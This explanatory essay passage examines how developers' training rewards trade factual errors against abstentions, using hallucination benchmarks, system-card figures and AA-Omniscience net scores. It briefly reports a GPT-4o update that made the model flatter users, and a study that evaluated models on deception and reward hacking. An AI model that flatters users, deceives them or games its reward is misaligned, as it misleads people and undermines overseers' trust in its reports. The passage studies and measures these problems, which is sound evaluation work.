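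OpenAI identified a faulty training signal in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), the company explained that it had given a lot of weight to users' immediate ratings, such as thumbs-up. Training on these ratings would probably also discourage abstention, since participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers.

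*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) is a more detailed disclosure. It describes an experiment at OpenAI that used realistic synthetic conversations to test a model under uncertainty, pressure or competing incentives. In one kind of conversation, for example, the model has to acknowledge uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion. The rewarded traits included truthfulness, awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, openness to correction, fairness and concern for human welfare.

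The researchers mixed a small fraction of this material into otherwise standard reinforcement learning data. They compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing, but without the trait data. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, honesty, harmful advice, health and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). If the trait data had made no difference, each model would have done better on about half. The result is well beyond chance if the evaluations are independent, but many measure related behaviours, so the count overstates the evidence.

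The improvement also extended to subjects left out of training. Training on health conversations alone improved results on deception and reward hacking, and training without health or science conversations still improved answers graded against doctors' criteria. Prompts designed to draw out bad health advice, including factual errors, had less effect on the trait-trained model than on the comparison model.

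This is the best public evidence that rewarding honesty can work within a realistic training mixture. But Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded several traits together, so the effect of rewarding honesty about uncertainty alone is unknown. Their summary also reports that 44 evaluations improved but doesn't give answer rates, so readers can't tell whether the model became more truthful by saying "I don't know" to questions it would have answered correctly.

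### Error rates that developers publish

OpenAI's system cards contain more about hallucination rates than about the rewards used in training. OpenAI reports that on FActScore's biography prompts, the reasoning version of GPT-5 had an average hallucination rate of 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. Browsing therefore lowered the rate by nearly three-quarters without any change in training.

Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that, in a comparison by OpenAI on high-stakes questions such as medical and legal ones, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant. The number could have fallen because a larger share of claims were true or because the answers contained fewer claims. Halving the number of claims at the same factual precision would also halve the number of false ones.

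OpenAI also said that inaccurate claims fell by 37.3% on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Such a test can favour the newer model. If users flagged the errors of an older model, the test concentrates on that model's weak points, and a new model with the same overall error rate but different weak points would do better on it.

More specific figures are available for GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in late October 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* calls the model a significant step up on factuality. The table gives error rates on OpenAI's internal set of error-inducing prompts, reported in Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The older model's rate at maximum effort is computed from the reported fall of 18 percentage points.

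| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% |
| Maximum | 22.3% | 4.3% |

The newer model made far fewer errors at both settings. But the setting mattered about as much as the model, since more reasoning cut the older model's errors by more than half and the newer one's by about three-quarters. A model's training reward is the same at every setting, so we can't infer the reward from a single error rate. An error rate of 4.3% also doesn't show how many of the other 95.7% of responses were correct answers and how many were abstentions. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the result is specific to this benchmark and that everyday conversations may differ.

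Published rates can also change while the model stays the same. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies that the figures changed to 2% and 9.4% within about three hours. Astra's advantage therefore grew from about 66% fewer hallucinations to about 79% fewer. OpenAI said it had made corrections so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available models' performance. Outsiders can't tell which figures are more accurate without the individual responses and the grading rules.

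A company's decision to release a model can be better evidence of its priorities than the model's error rates. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to write shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that an addendum to the model's system card, published the same day, listed higher factual error rates for the new version than for the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. The rates were still below those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model OpenAI had used in August.

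On OpenAI's health questions, the average answer became 12% shorter, and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI adjusts that score for length, so shorter answers alone don't explain the drop. OpenAI measured the extra errors before it released the update, which suggests it accepted some loss of factuality for a better style. That decision doesn't show how OpenAI weighs an error against an abstention, because the addendum shows error rates only in a chart and doesn't separate abstentions from correct answers.

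### AA-Omniscience and the net score

Outside testing makes it easier to compare companies. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering.

The main result is a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions count as zero. Anthropic's system cards also use a net score for factual questions. The calculation is the same as for TruthRL's truthfulness measure, with $L = 1$ and a threshold of 50%.

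The test's hallucination rate is easier to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it can be high even when most answers are right. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and the rate rises to 50% even though the model is more useful and no less truthful. By the same definition, o4-mini has a hallucination rate of 99% and GPT-5-thinking-mini has a rate of 33%, based on the SimpleQA results in OpenAI's announcement.

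In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of questions answered correctly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining, was about 86%. That is about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, so of the questions it attempted, it got about 61% right.

The table compares it with two of the leaders at the start of November 2026. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy and the net score for Claude Fable 5.1, and the net score and the hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Carbon. The other figures follow from the definitions. Rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

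| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57 | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 37 | 22 | 5 |
| Partial or not attempted | 6 | 10 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 20 | 46 | 54 |
| Penalty $L$ at which the total score is 0 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 13 |

The GPT-5.5 figures come from the original test. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so GPT-5.5 would probably score below 20 on it.

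Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. Per 100 questions, it gave about 9 more correct answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the error penalty is below about 0.54. With a penalty of $L = 3$, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the three models with the highest net scores. Its net score was therefore at most 46, which at that hallucination rate means it answered at most about half the questions correctly. It may have declined questions it could have answered.

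Some of the questions are public, so developers could have trained on them. If they did, it has had little effect on the scores. Across 86 models, the scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points.

### A year of changing places

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero when the test came out in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro soon led with a score of 13, mainly because of its accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's strong position at launch to low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's to higher accuracy.

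The ranking of companies has since changed. By April 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. By November, two Google models had the lowest rates, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led on accuracy but gave wrong answers to more than two-thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly. A low hallucination rate is evidently not a fixed trait of one company's models, so a single release is a poor guide to a company's general attitude to errors.

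These changes also suggest that developers can alter how often a model abstains from one generation to the next, but they don't establish how. Developers may have changed the reward, though generations also differ in pretraining data and model size. Artificial Analysis suggested, for instance, that Grok 4's early lead in accuracy might come from its very large number of parameters. A model that knows more can raise its net score without getting better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

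### Inferring the reward from the answers

These results put an upper limit on each model's training penalty $L$ only if we assume the model was an ideal learner. An ideal learner answers only when its chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$, so its accuracy on attempted questions must also be above that threshold. This means that its ratio of correct to wrong answers, shown in the last row of the table, must exceed $L$. Under that assumption, the three models' penalties would have been below 1.5, 3.1 and 13.

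These are only upper limits, because the average doesn't show how accurate the least certain answers are. A model that is 99% confident in most of its answers and 20% confident in a few would have a high ratio of right to wrong answers, even though its penalty for errors may have been very small. Estimating the threshold itself would require knowing how often the model is right when its confidence is barely high enough for it to answer.

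The upper limit can also be wrong for real models. TruthRL's Llama model, trained with $L = 1$, was right on only a third of the MuSiQue questions it attempted without retrieval, a ratio of right to wrong answers of about 0.5. An estimate based on that ratio would put the penalty at 0.5 at most, half its real value. The model had misjudged its chances on harder questions, and an outsider cannot distinguish that from training with a low penalty.

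A controlled comparison would be much more informative. It would test two versions of one model that differ only in the reward, with the same instructions, tools and reasoning effort, and count each version's correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. The experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues comes close, because both of its models started from the same point and received the same amount of training. Running both on AA-Omniscience and publishing the three counts would show whether rewarding honesty made the model decline the questions it would have got wrong, or just decline more questions in general.
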